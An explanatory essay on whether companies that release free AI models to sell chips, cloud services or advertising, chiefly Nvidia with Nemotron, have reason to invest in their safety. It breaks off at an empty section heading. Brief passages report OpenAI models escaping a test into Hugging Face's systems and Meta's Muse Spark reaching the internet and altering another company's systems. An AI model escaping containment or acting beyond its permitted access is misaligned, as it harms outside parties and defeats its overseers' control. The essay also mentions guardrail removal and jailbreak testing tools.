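# Safety investment in AI models released to sell chips, cloud services and advertising

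## Why companies give AI models away to sell chips, cloud services and advertising

Nemotron is a family of AI models that Nvidia, the American chip company, has published since 2023. Anyone may download the models, run them and build products on them without paying Nvidia. The current generation, Nemotron 3, came out in late 2025 and 2026 in three sizes: Nano for quick, simple tasks, Super for harder planning, and Ultra for the most demanding reasoning. The engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, which interviewed Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro about the project, put the family's total downloads above 100 million.

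Nvidia's income comes from hardware. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from its data center business. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put the share at about 93 percent.

Nvidia designed some of its free models to suit the expensive chips it sells. A model consists of billions of numbers, and a computer processes them faster and with less power when each takes up fewer bits of memory. Most developers train at higher precision and shrink the numbers afterwards, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. According to ByteByteGo, Nvidia trained its larger Nemotron models with four-bit numbers from the start because its engineers knew that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, would do four-bit arithmetic quickly.

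Alibaba, Google, Meta and others also give models away while earning their money from something else. Each has to decide how much to test a model before release, how widely to release it and how long to maintain it. Model sellers, whose main revenue comes from access to their own models, face the same decisions. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. A model seller whose model does harm puts its main product at risk. People disagree about whether a company that earns its money from chips, cloud services or advertising has as good a reason to be careful, and the answer depends largely on what the company hopes to gain by giving the model away.

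### Loss leaders and complements

A loss leader is a product that a company sells below cost, or gives away, to attract buyers for another product that earns the profit. A complement is a product that people want more of when another becomes cheaper or better. For example, cheaper flights to Miami raise demand for hotel rooms there. Chips are a complement of AI models because models need chips to run.

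The software developer Joel Spolsky turned this idea into a theory of business strategy in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). When a product's complements get cheaper, demand for the product rises and its maker can sell more or charge more, so every company gains from having its complements sell for as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, reached when many rivals sell goods that buyers cannot tell apart. A smart company therefore tries to turn its complements into commodities, and with software it can do this by paying programmers to write it and then giving it away. Spolsky used this theory to explain why companies supported open-source software. He argued that IBM was funding it because IBM was becoming a consulting business, and consultants sell more when software is cheap, and that Netscape gave away its web browser to sell servers.

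*Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the same idea, describes a defensive motive. A company that dominates one layer of a product tries to keep the neighboring layer so competitive that no rival monopolist can emerge there.

Spolsky used "price" to mean everything a buyer spends on a product, including the time it takes to install it and learn to use it. Likewise, a free AI model can still be expensive to use, because someone has to pay for the machines that run it, which Nvidia sells.

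In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Thirty-three days later Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* by the analyst firm RedMonk. The fall was awkward for Spolsky's theory, which implies that a good free model should help a chip maker. Investors probably feared that DeepSeek had found a way to get good AI out of fewer chips, in which case a better model partly replaces chips as well as creating demand for them. The fall was temporary. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 while free models kept improving, as Spolsky's theory would predict. But model sellers were also buying computing on a huge scale, and the revenue figures do not separate those purchases from the demand created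 by free models.

Spolsky also described how the strategy can go wrong. Sun Microsystems sold computers but promoted Java, which let the same program run on any computer and so helped make Sun's computers interchangeable with its rivals'. A chip maker takes a similar risk when it releases a model that runs equally well on every brand of chip. Four-bit training for Blackwell reduces that risk for Nvidia. So does CUDA, the software layer through which programmers use Nvidia's chips, because researchers who start on CUDA tend to build things that work best there.

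### Nvidia's stated reasons, and the $26 billion

Catanzaro explained Nvidia's reasons in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026. He said Nemotron serves two purposes.

Nvidia's first reason is to learn what to build. Its chips speed up a narrow set of calculations and leave the rest to other companies' processors, so its designers must predict which calculations will matter. That depends on how people will build models, such as how many bits they will use for each number, or whether they will split a model into many parts, called experts, and run only a few at a time. Nvidia can't simply ask its customers, who spend heavily to find such things out and keep the answers to themselves, so it trains its own models. Kari Briski, another leader of the project, gave Big Technology the same reason and added that Nvidia uses the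 lessons to design storage and networking as well as processors.

The second purpose is to enlarge the market. Nvidia works with cloud companies, start-ups, old industrial firms and governments, and it may sell more hardware whenever any of them does more with AI. To this end, it gives away more than models. On an Nvidia podcast, Catanzaro defined Nemotron as models together with datasets and methods, and in the *Interconnects* interview he said Nvidia would be content if a dataset or technique led somebody to take up AI work.

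Catanzaro said charity had nothing to do with Nemotron, which he called "a business decision". He isn't a neutral source on his own project, but a company seeking goodwill would have claimed a charitable motive, and his account is consistent with what Nvidia sells.

The term "loss leader" only loosely fits Nemotron's first job, which is to inform chip design. A shop that sells milk at a loss gets nothing from the milk itself, but Nvidia would have reason to train Nemotron even if no outsider ever downloaded it, because the training informs the next chip. Nvidia therefore needs less reason to publish the model. ByteByteGo gave part of that reason, which is that engineers easily fool themselves about a model they keep private, and outside users correct them. Nemotron also differs from the milk because a customer who comes for milk is already in the shop with the other goods, whereas a developer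 who downloads Nemotron may run it on a competitor's chips.

Neither helping chip designers nor growing the market is a safety goal. Chip designers can learn everything they need from a model that never refuses a dangerous request. Companies trying to grow the market have more reason to care about safety, to the extent that businesses avoid models that misbehave. ByteByteGo mentioned safety as a side benefit of openness, arguing that more people can inspect an open model and find its faults.

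It is unclear how much Nvidia spends on open models, despite a widely repeated figure of $26 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company would invest that amount in building them over five years, citing a financial filing. In its quarterly report for the period ended October 26, 2025, Nvidia listed the same amount as the total of its multi-year agreements to rent computing from cloud companies. It expected to pay $1 billion in the rest of fiscal 2026, $6 billion in each of the next two years, $5 billion in fiscal 2029, $4 billion in 2030 and $4 billion from 2031 on. It planned to use the agreements for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its own computing service. Nvidia did not mention open models in its note on these commitments, but warned that the total will shrink if the cloud companies cut, cancel or resell some of the capacity.

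The changes in the total also look more like those of a set of rental contracts than a research budget. The total was $12.6 billion three months earlier, according to the finance chief's commentary that Boardroom Alpha reproduced, and $29 billion in the August 2026 results, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Such contracts can have little to do with Nvidia's own models. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) described one that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity the cloud company CoreWeave doesn't sell to others through 2032. Nvidia's filing didn't list the commitments by supplier, so the $26 billion may or may not include that contract.

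The $26 billion is a commitment to rent computing, and open models account for an unknown part of it. Some of that computing very likely trains Nemotron, since that work is research and development, and The Decoder reported that executives had confirmed the investment plans in interviews. Staff numbers give a firmer idea of the effort. Catanzaro estimated that about 500 people worked more or less full-time on Nemotron technologies in early 2026, and some 2,000 were invited to the project's general meeting. Even if all $26 billion went to models, it would be less than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for the three months to October 2026, so lack of money would not explain a shortfall in safety work on Nemotron.

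Nvidia is also expanding into the distribution of other developers' free models. It has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the website where developers share more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, promised that users of the site would not need Nvidia computing. Nvidia gives up fairly little by promising this, because it gains from almost any popular model, whoever made it, as long as most people run their models on its chips.

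Nvidia also backs companies that make their money by charging for models. In the quarterly report for October 2025, it disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and a letter of intent about investing in OpenAI. By August 2026, according to GfxSpeak, it had also committed credit support of up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. A chip maker that wanted only to push the price of models to zero would be unlikely to finance these companies, so Spolsky's argument explains only part of Nvidia's conduct. The simpler motive of selling chips to everybody explains the rest.

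### Cloud companies, advertising companies and mixed cases

Giving away a model can lead directly to sales for a company that rents out computing. Businesses that adopt the model need somewhere to run it, and the company can offer a ready-to-use version on its own cloud. RedMonk gives this as part of the reason Alibaba and Google have pushed harder on models than Amazon and Microsoft. But Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that if he had spent billions on a model, he would not give it away. Amazon already benefits from other companies' free models without paying to develop them, because it rents machines to people who run them.

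Giving models away helps advertising less directly than it helps chip or cloud sales. A person who runs Meta's Llama model on a private server sees no advertisements and brings Meta no revenue. RedMonk therefore treats advertising mainly as a source of funds, with margins high enough to pay for technology that may prove useful to the main business. The defensive motive in *Laws of Tech* probably explains more. A company that reaches its users through software has reason to fear a single supplier of that software. Spolsky made a similar point about the media group AOL Time Warner, which stood to benefit if nobody could charge for web browsers.

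RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and companies drop tactics that no longer benefit them. Of the 96 models that the firm was tracking in September 2026, 51 percent were open in some way, and several developers, including Meta, had switched from open to closed or from closed to open. In the table below, "open" means that anyone may download the weights, even if the license restricts commercial use. The entries for Alibaba, Google and Meta are based on RedMonk's account.

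| Company | Main source of revenue | Model families | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and systems for data centers ($107.6 billion of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026) | Nemotron; Cosmos and GR00T for robots | Open |
| AMD | Processors for data centers and personal computers | Instella | Open |
| Huawei | Telecom equipment and consumer devices; also AI chips and cloud | Pangu | Mixed: some versions open since 2025 |
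| Alibaba | Online retail; also cloud | Qwen | Mixed: the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max has a standard open license, the 2.4-trillion one a restrictive license |
| Amazon | Retail; also cloud | Nova | Closed |
| Microsoft | Cloud and business software | Phi, MAI | Mixed: Phi open, MAI closed at its launch in 2025 |
| Google | Advertising; also cloud, its own AI chips and paid models | Gemini, Gemma | Mixed: Gemini closed, Gemma open |
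| Tencent | Games and social networks; also advertising, payments and cloud | Hunyuan | Mixed: many versions open |
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, Muse | Mixed: Llama open, Muse Spark closed with a promise to open it |

Nvidia and AMD are clearly chip makers and Meta is clearly an ad-funded company, but most of the others are harder to classify. Alibaba and Amazon earn more from retail than from renting out computers, but count as cloud companies here because their models support their cloud businesses. Huawei competes with Nvidia in AI chips but also sells many other products. Tencent could fit several categories.

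Google is the hardest company to classify. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, but it also rents out computing, designs its own AI chips, charges for access to Gemini, and gives away Gemma, a family of smaller models that it trains on Gemini's output. An outsider cannot tell which of these businesses motivates Google's work on safety, so any comparison that treats Google only as an advertising company will mislead. A milder form of this problem affects the whole group, because companies with different sources of revenue also differ in size, country and the capability of their models.

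### Open weights, guardrails and safety investment

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they determine what the finished model can do. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests to them, while customers of an open-weight model have their own copy. Weights alone do not show how a developer made the model. Nvidia also publishes training data and recipes for many of its models, so others can check and repeat the work. Most companies that release weights do not publish this much.

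The main training run gives a model broad abilities but teaches it little about how to behave. Developers teach that in post-training. According to ByteByteGo, they usually train the model on selected examples of good answers first, then have it practice tasks and reward the right outcomes. Developers can use the same methods to teach the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Anyone else who has the weights can also use these methods to strengthen or remove those refusals.

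A guardrail is a filter or rule, inside or around a model, that blocks harmful requests or answers. One common kind is a second, smaller model that reads each request before the main model does. On a hosted service, the company runs the filter and customers cannot switch it off. People who download a model's weights can choose whether to use one. Nvidia publishes filter models but cannot make anyone install them. Guardrails also sometimes block legitimate requests. RedMonk reports that during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, the leading closed models refused to help with the defense, so its staff turned to GLM, an open-weight Chinese model.

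Safety investment is the money, staff and computing a company commits, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the harm a model may do. It starts with testing before release, when the company tries to find out what malicious users could do with the model and how easily users can get around its refusals. Some companies, including Nvidia, publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release a model. Testing requires experts and computing time, and acting on bad results adds to the cost.

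Staged release means giving access in steps, perhaps to outside testers first, then to customers of a hosted service, and only then to anyone who wants the weights. During the delay, a competitor's model may win the developers the company hoped to attract, but the company can observe real use while it is still able to change or withdraw the model.

Post-release support covers fixes, monitoring, incident handling, and notice before a model is retired. A company that hosts a model can correct it for every user overnight. After publishing a model's weights, a company can release a better version and urge people to switch, but the old copies keep working for as long as anyone has them.

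## The case that free models get too little safety work

The case against trusting chip makers, cloud companies and ad-funded companies to make their free models safe has five premises:

1. The company profits from how widely people use the model, whoever they are and whatever they do with it.
2. Most of the harm falls on third parties, who are neither the company nor its customers.
3. Once people have downloaded the model, the company has no account to suspend and no usage to watch.
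4. Inside the company the model is a cost, and managers keep costs down.
5. Release dates follow chip launches and conferences, so safety testing has to fit the calendar.

If all of this is true, the company has less to lose than one that sells its models. It gains by releasing early and widely, bears little of the resulting harm, and has no reason to test more than its customers demand.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Economists, safety researchers, journalists and a rival laboratory have made parts of it separately, and several of them might reject the conclusion. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the broader campaign against open weights and found nobody who admitted to being one. Most AI safety organizations had stayed neutral.

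"Too little" must mean less safety work than society would choose after counting the benefits of openness, which extra testing delays. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power among these benefits.

### Profit from any use

Jensen Huang stated the first premise in July 2026, while arguing that Washington should not ban Chinese open models. He said that good AI leads to more use wherever it comes from, and "whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, 2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) made the broader point that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights.

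Nvidia profits when people use free models more, though the link between use and profit is weaker for cloud companies and weaker still for Meta. Nvidia doesn't need business from criminals, who probably account for a tiny share of the demand for chips. The problem for safety is that refusals and filters can put off legitimate users, which reduces sales, while preventing a crime brings in almost no revenue.

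Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that making a complement cheap is ordinary competition, as when Android and much of cloud computing were built on Linux, which is free. That is a good answer to anyone who finds the strategy sinister, but ordinary competition can still harm people who are not party to the sale, as it does when it causes pollution.

### Harm to outsiders

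The economics of this is simple enough to write in one line. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the private payoff of a laboratory that is deciding how to release a model as

U = π − χJ

where π is the profit from the chosen form of release, J is the expected harm, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of that harm which the laboratory bears. A laboratory with χ close to zero chooses whatever form of release earns most, even if J is enormous. Commey concludes that open release can be "privately excessive" when it attracts complements or drives adoption while outsiders pay for misuse.

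Commey does not estimate χ for any company. Commey also describes the opposite failure, in which a seller protecting its subscription revenue may restrict a model more than society would want because it ignores what defenders lose without it. Charging for a model does not remove the risk to outsiders either. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had not been released as open weights escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that even a provider that charges for access may invest too little in preventing everyday errors.

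The critics' argument therefore requires χ to be lower at a chip maker than at a model seller. This is plausible, because few data centers would switch to another brand of chip if Nemotron helped somebody write malware, whereas a similar scandal at OpenAI would affect the product it depends on for revenue. But this is an inference about how buyers would behave, and nobody has measured it.

### No account to suspend

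In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by researchers with no model to sell, also calls open-weight releases irreversible and says it is unclear who should be held responsible for a model that somebody has modified to do harm. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models whose guardrails users have deliberately removed.

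Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning people did this while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

The best-supported premise is that developers cannot recall a model or see how people use it once it has been downloaded, whether or not they sell chips or advertising. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, cannot recall gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, just as Nvidia cannot recall Nemotron. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Britt, four US senators wrote that companies must keep monitoring their models' performance and disclose new developments that affect safety. Any developer of a downloadable model can only partly do this, because it can retest its own copy and collect reports from others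 but cannot see what users are doing.

It is also unclear whether losing control of a model after release leads a company to do more safety work or less. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reasonably concludes that testing before release matters more when the release cannot be undone. A company might instead do less, since it will never see most of the misuse or have to pay a team to deal with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leans toward the pessimistic answer, calling private incentives to build robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models "currently limited". That judgment, too, covers every developer of such models, not only those that sell chips, cloud services or advertising.

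Defenders of free models can reply that releasing one more adds little danger when equally capable ones are already available. OpenAI's tests before the release of gpt-oss support this. The larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biology that could help someone make a weapon, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

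### A cost to keep down

The claim that managers treat a free model as a cost is about their motives, and there is little evidence for it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, come closest to testing it. They used data from Hugging Face to estimate an economic model in which owners choose how open to be and developers then choose what to build on. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs in the same period, so a free model does look like a net cost at first. But Jamison and Yu think owners accept the loss because what they learn from outside developers improves their next generation of models and wins more users later. An owner with that plan has a reason to protect the model's reputation. The study also measured the costs of openness in general, and safety work may be a small part of them.

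Companies' conduct is ambiguous evidence. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Meta may have skipped the assessment to save money, but it may equally have done it and kept it private, since the framework did not commit it to publishing anything.

OpenAI, however, delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Its staff trained the model to perform malicious tasks to find out how dangerous bad actors could make it. Downloads of gpt-oss bring OpenAI no direct revenue, so a company may invest in safety even for a model it gives away. Critics of chip makers could still argue that this example supports their view, because OpenAI had a paid business that a scandal could have hurt.

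### Release dates

No critic seems to have made the argument about release dates in print, so the dates themselves are the only evidence for it. Nvidia launched Nemotron 4 Super in December 2026 at its own conference, GTC Washington (Martindale, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, 2026). In a press release the same month, Nvidia announced new open models and tools for finance, robotics, self-driving cars and health care. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, may be an exception. It came out in August, and International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) connected it with Huang's campaign against restrictions on open models.

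Even a consistent pattern of releasing models at company conferences would prove little about testing. A conference date puts a company under pressure to ship even if it finds a fault the week before, but it gives testers extra weeks if the model is finished early and held until the event. Outsiders would need to know when testing ended and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch.

Companies that sell models also face time pressure. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and four days later visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai were stopping at the Kimi booth.

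### MacCarthy's argument for equal duties

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues for more safety work on different grounds. His *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) responds to the Trump administration's apparent decision to leave such models out of its voluntary reviews. He thinks banning open models as a class would be "a terrible idea", but he would require developers of any capable model to reduce the foreseeable risks of its ordinary use to an acceptable level. He considers publishing the weights a "separate business decision" that doesn't change that duty.

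MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing firm had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy finds it absurd that this plan should excuse Meta from testing version 1.2 as rigorously as version 1.1.

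Critics usually object that such testing is pointless because anyone can remove an open model's guardrails, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy concedes the danger but replies that people can also defeat the safety features of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their answers.

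This comparison leaves out two differences. Fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the developer's own service, where staff can watch and stop it, and distillation leaves the original model's guardrails in place. There are two better replies. Commey notes that default safeguards can still deter casual misusers even if experts remove them. And in the Muse Spark incident, a model misbehaved during a test even though no user wanted it to attack a stranger. Safety work against that kind of failure protects everyone who runs the model unmodified.

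Another objection is that a government cannot enforce a ban on a dangerous open model, since copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get models through Hugging Face or run them on the big cloud services, which US law can reach, and that a ban would leave the rest with underground sources that are far less convenient. He admits that the ban would not reach foreign companies and servers, and looks to cooperation with China to deal with them. This gap is large because Chinese companies make most of the capable open models.

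MacCarthy's principle applies whatever a company's motives, so Nvidia would owe the same care as OpenAI even if every suspicion about its incentives were false. Some proposed rules take a similar approach. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory requirements based on a model's capability, including evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

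### The interests of model sellers

Model sellers lose business to free models, so their warnings deserve some suspicion. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI remaining scarce. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules shield the largest companies from competitors. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) raised the same concern in November.

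Amodei denies that he is protecting Anthropic's business. He acknowledges that a ban on open models would shield US companies from competition, but he opposes one and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's.

A company's commercial interest also predicts its position less well than one might expect. Google and OpenAI mostly offer closed models, but both signed an open letter, led by Huang, urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

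Nobody can recall published weights, and readers can check this even when the claim comes from a rival with a commercial interest. That interest matters more when the rival is guessing about what happens inside Nvidia or Meta.

### Predictions

Nvidia, OpenAI and Moonshot all lose control of the weights they publish, so comparing Nemotron with a closed model would mostly measure the effect of openness. The fair comparison is between free models of similar capability from companies with different sources of revenue. If the source of revenue matters in the way the argument implies, then:

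- Chip makers, cloud companies and ad-funded companies will publish fewer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, than model sellers publish for their own open-weight models.
- In independent tests, their models will comply with more requests that endanger outsiders. They will do about as well as others on faults that paying customers notice, such as wrong answers or leaked data.
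- A company with both open and closed models will do more safety work on the closed ones. Meta and Google allow this comparison within a single company, although Google's open models are smaller and may need less testing.
- These companies will rarely delay or cancel a release because of a safety result.
- After release, they will issue few safety fixes and report few incidents.

The most informative comparison is between how well a company handles harm to outsiders and how well it handles faults that customers notice, because a company that was merely careless or short of skilled testers would do badly on both. The strongest evidence against the argument would be a case where a chip maker held back a finished model because of a safety result and lost business as a result.

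## The case that selling chips or cloud services gives reason to make models safe

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta say that publishing models makes AI safer. Their executives have said much less about whether earning money elsewhere makes a company more careful with its models, so the argument for that has to rest mostly on what these companies sell and who buys it.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 24, 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Jensen Huang shared their letter in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with coordinating it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories, who numbered more than 270 by August 3. They include the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel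 and the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Meta also signed, three months after it shipped Muse Spark, which AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes as its first closed model. Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend. Anthropic had not signed when Axios covered the letter a few days later. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models had started the debate over restrictions, are not on the August list, and neither is Anthropic.

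Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems. On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that intruders can breach closed models too, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

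The signatories made no promises about their own testing. They also asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That request is hard to reconcile with their concession about control, because if an attack is the first proof that a model is dangerous, the attackers already have the weights.

### Nvidia's security alliance

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their guardrails, but says closed models carry the same risks. It wants developers to pair openness with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs.

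By August 4 the alliance had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* pointed out that OpenAI had signed the letter but did not join the alliance, and that Anthropic did not join either.

The alliance has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would warn the people affected, look for controls that keep failing and publish advice. Publishers can't see how people use a downloaded model, and these reports could partly make up for that. But SAFE was only a draft open for comment in August, and it covers attacks involving AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. It would be of little use against someone who asks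 a model about pathogens at home.

### Huang on safety

Huang has held roughly the same position since at least June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that companies should develop AI publicly if they want it to be safe, not "in a dark room" (Fortune, 2025). The remark was a criticism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. After meeting senators in July 2026, Huang told reporters that "we need open weight for safety" (*Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren complained the same day that he would not answer Congress's questions in public. The Commerce Department was then finishing its plan for reviewing advanced models.

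Huang's statements grew stricter in the autumn. Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that a laboratory should not release a product it cannot control, and should close if it cannot contain its experiments. He also supported outside safety auditors. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, reports that in October Huang said the industry should accept "no incidents" of AI-caused cybersecurity harm, while OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that some hacks might have to be accepted to get AI's benefits.

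Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and mostly proposes containment, which means running each agent in a sealed environment, as a browser does with a website, and watching what it does. In the same October interview he called AI "completely in our control" and dismissed warnings that it could end civilization. If he sincerely believes this, Nvidia may spend generously on containment and very little on testing for catastrophic abilities because of his beliefs, not because of how it earns its revenue.

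### Business buyers

A bank that builds a customer-service agent on a free model has to answer to its regulator if the agent leaks account details, so it will prefer a model with published test results and working filters. Nvidia and Microsoft sell to thousands of such businesses, directly or through others, and they lose sales whenever one of these businesses decides that AI is too risky to adopt.

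McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, a teaching article for business students, comes close to this argument when it calls security "both a risk and a selling point" and notes that developers compete on reliability and security as well as test scores. HPE (2026), which sells servers to businesses, presents its work on open models as a way to build trust into software development. Capital One and Visa, two heavily regulated buyers, also gave the alliance tools that search software for vulnerabilities.

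Buyers, however, pay for protection against faults that hurt them, and Nvidia's own tools reflect this. Garak, its free scanner, checks whether a model leaks data or is vulnerable to prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) and jailbreaks (tricks that get past its refusals). OpenShell limits what an agent can see and do. Nvidia's two announcements about the alliance list dozens of tools, but none is specifically for testing whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Security staff could run that test with general tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates attacks on a model, but a bank, for example, has no commercial reason to pay for it.

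Even the demand for ordinary security seems to have arrived late. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, observes that for most of the AI boom everyone agreed security mattered, but few companies put it first.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because the victims are often the same businesses that buy chips and cloud services. If free models made hacking much worse, some of Nvidia's customers might slow their spending on AI. So Nvidia would bear some of the harm, but probably only a small share, because the damage would be spread across the whole industry and a hacked company may never learn which model the attacker used.

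### Room to delay

By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter saying that competition keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Huang told Klein he didn't believe this, arguing that nobody forces a laboratory to ship an untested product. If the employees are right, Nvidia is in a better position to slow down than their employers are.

A model seller that holds back a model for a month of testing loses a month of sales, and some customers may never return. Nvidia loses much less. It can learn what its next chips need from a model it keeps private. Developers who tire of waiting for Nemotron may turn to Qwen or Kimi, but many will still run those models on Nvidia's chips. A cloud company can also rent out machines to run somebody else's model while it tests its own. Delay still carries some risk for Nvidia, because developers might settle on models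 that work best on a rival's hardware. The Chinese model GLM-5 was trained entirely on Huawei's chips, according to AI Central.

Nvidia may also have better testing habits than most AI laboratories. Huang said the company puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification and 20 percent into design, while most AI laboratories put 80 percent into making models more capable. Chip makers verify so heavily because they can rarely repair a flaw once a chip has left the factory. Flaws in published weights are also hard to repair after release, so a company used to making chips might test them more thoroughly than one used to updating its software every week. Huang's figure is for Nvidia as a whole, however, and the Nemotron team may divide its time differently.

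The objection is that a company able to delay a release may still choose not to. There seems to be no public example of Nvidia holding back a finished model because of a safety result. OpenAI, which sells models, did delay a free model, gpt-oss, for more safety tests.

Huang's advice to others has also favored both caution and wide release. Two months before he told laboratories not to ship what they could not control, he urged Anthropic to offer everyone Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he argued that companies should harden powerful models through testing and rapid fixes instead of restricting them from the start, and that open models were available anyway. Rapid fixes make sense for Mythos because it would run on Anthropic's servers, but Nvidia can't fix the copies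 of Nemotron that people already have.

### Reputation and assets

A start-up that causes a disaster can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and it has less reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta could pay enormous damages, which makes them attractive to sue. Huang warned that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. In Commey's formula, the ability to pay damages should raise χ, the share of the harm that falls on the company.

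This argument depends more on a company's size than on whether it sells chips or models. It may help explain why Nvidia would be more careful than a small developer of open models, but it gives no reason to expect Nvidia to be more careful than OpenAI or Anthropic, which also have a great deal to lose.

The incentive also depends on someone being able to connect the harm to the company. The July signatories admitted that modified versions of open models are difficult to trace. If a criminal uses a free model that has been modified five times, the victim will struggle to show where it came from, let alone that the original developer was careless. A hosted service has accounts and logs that investigators can request.

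### Outside scrutiny

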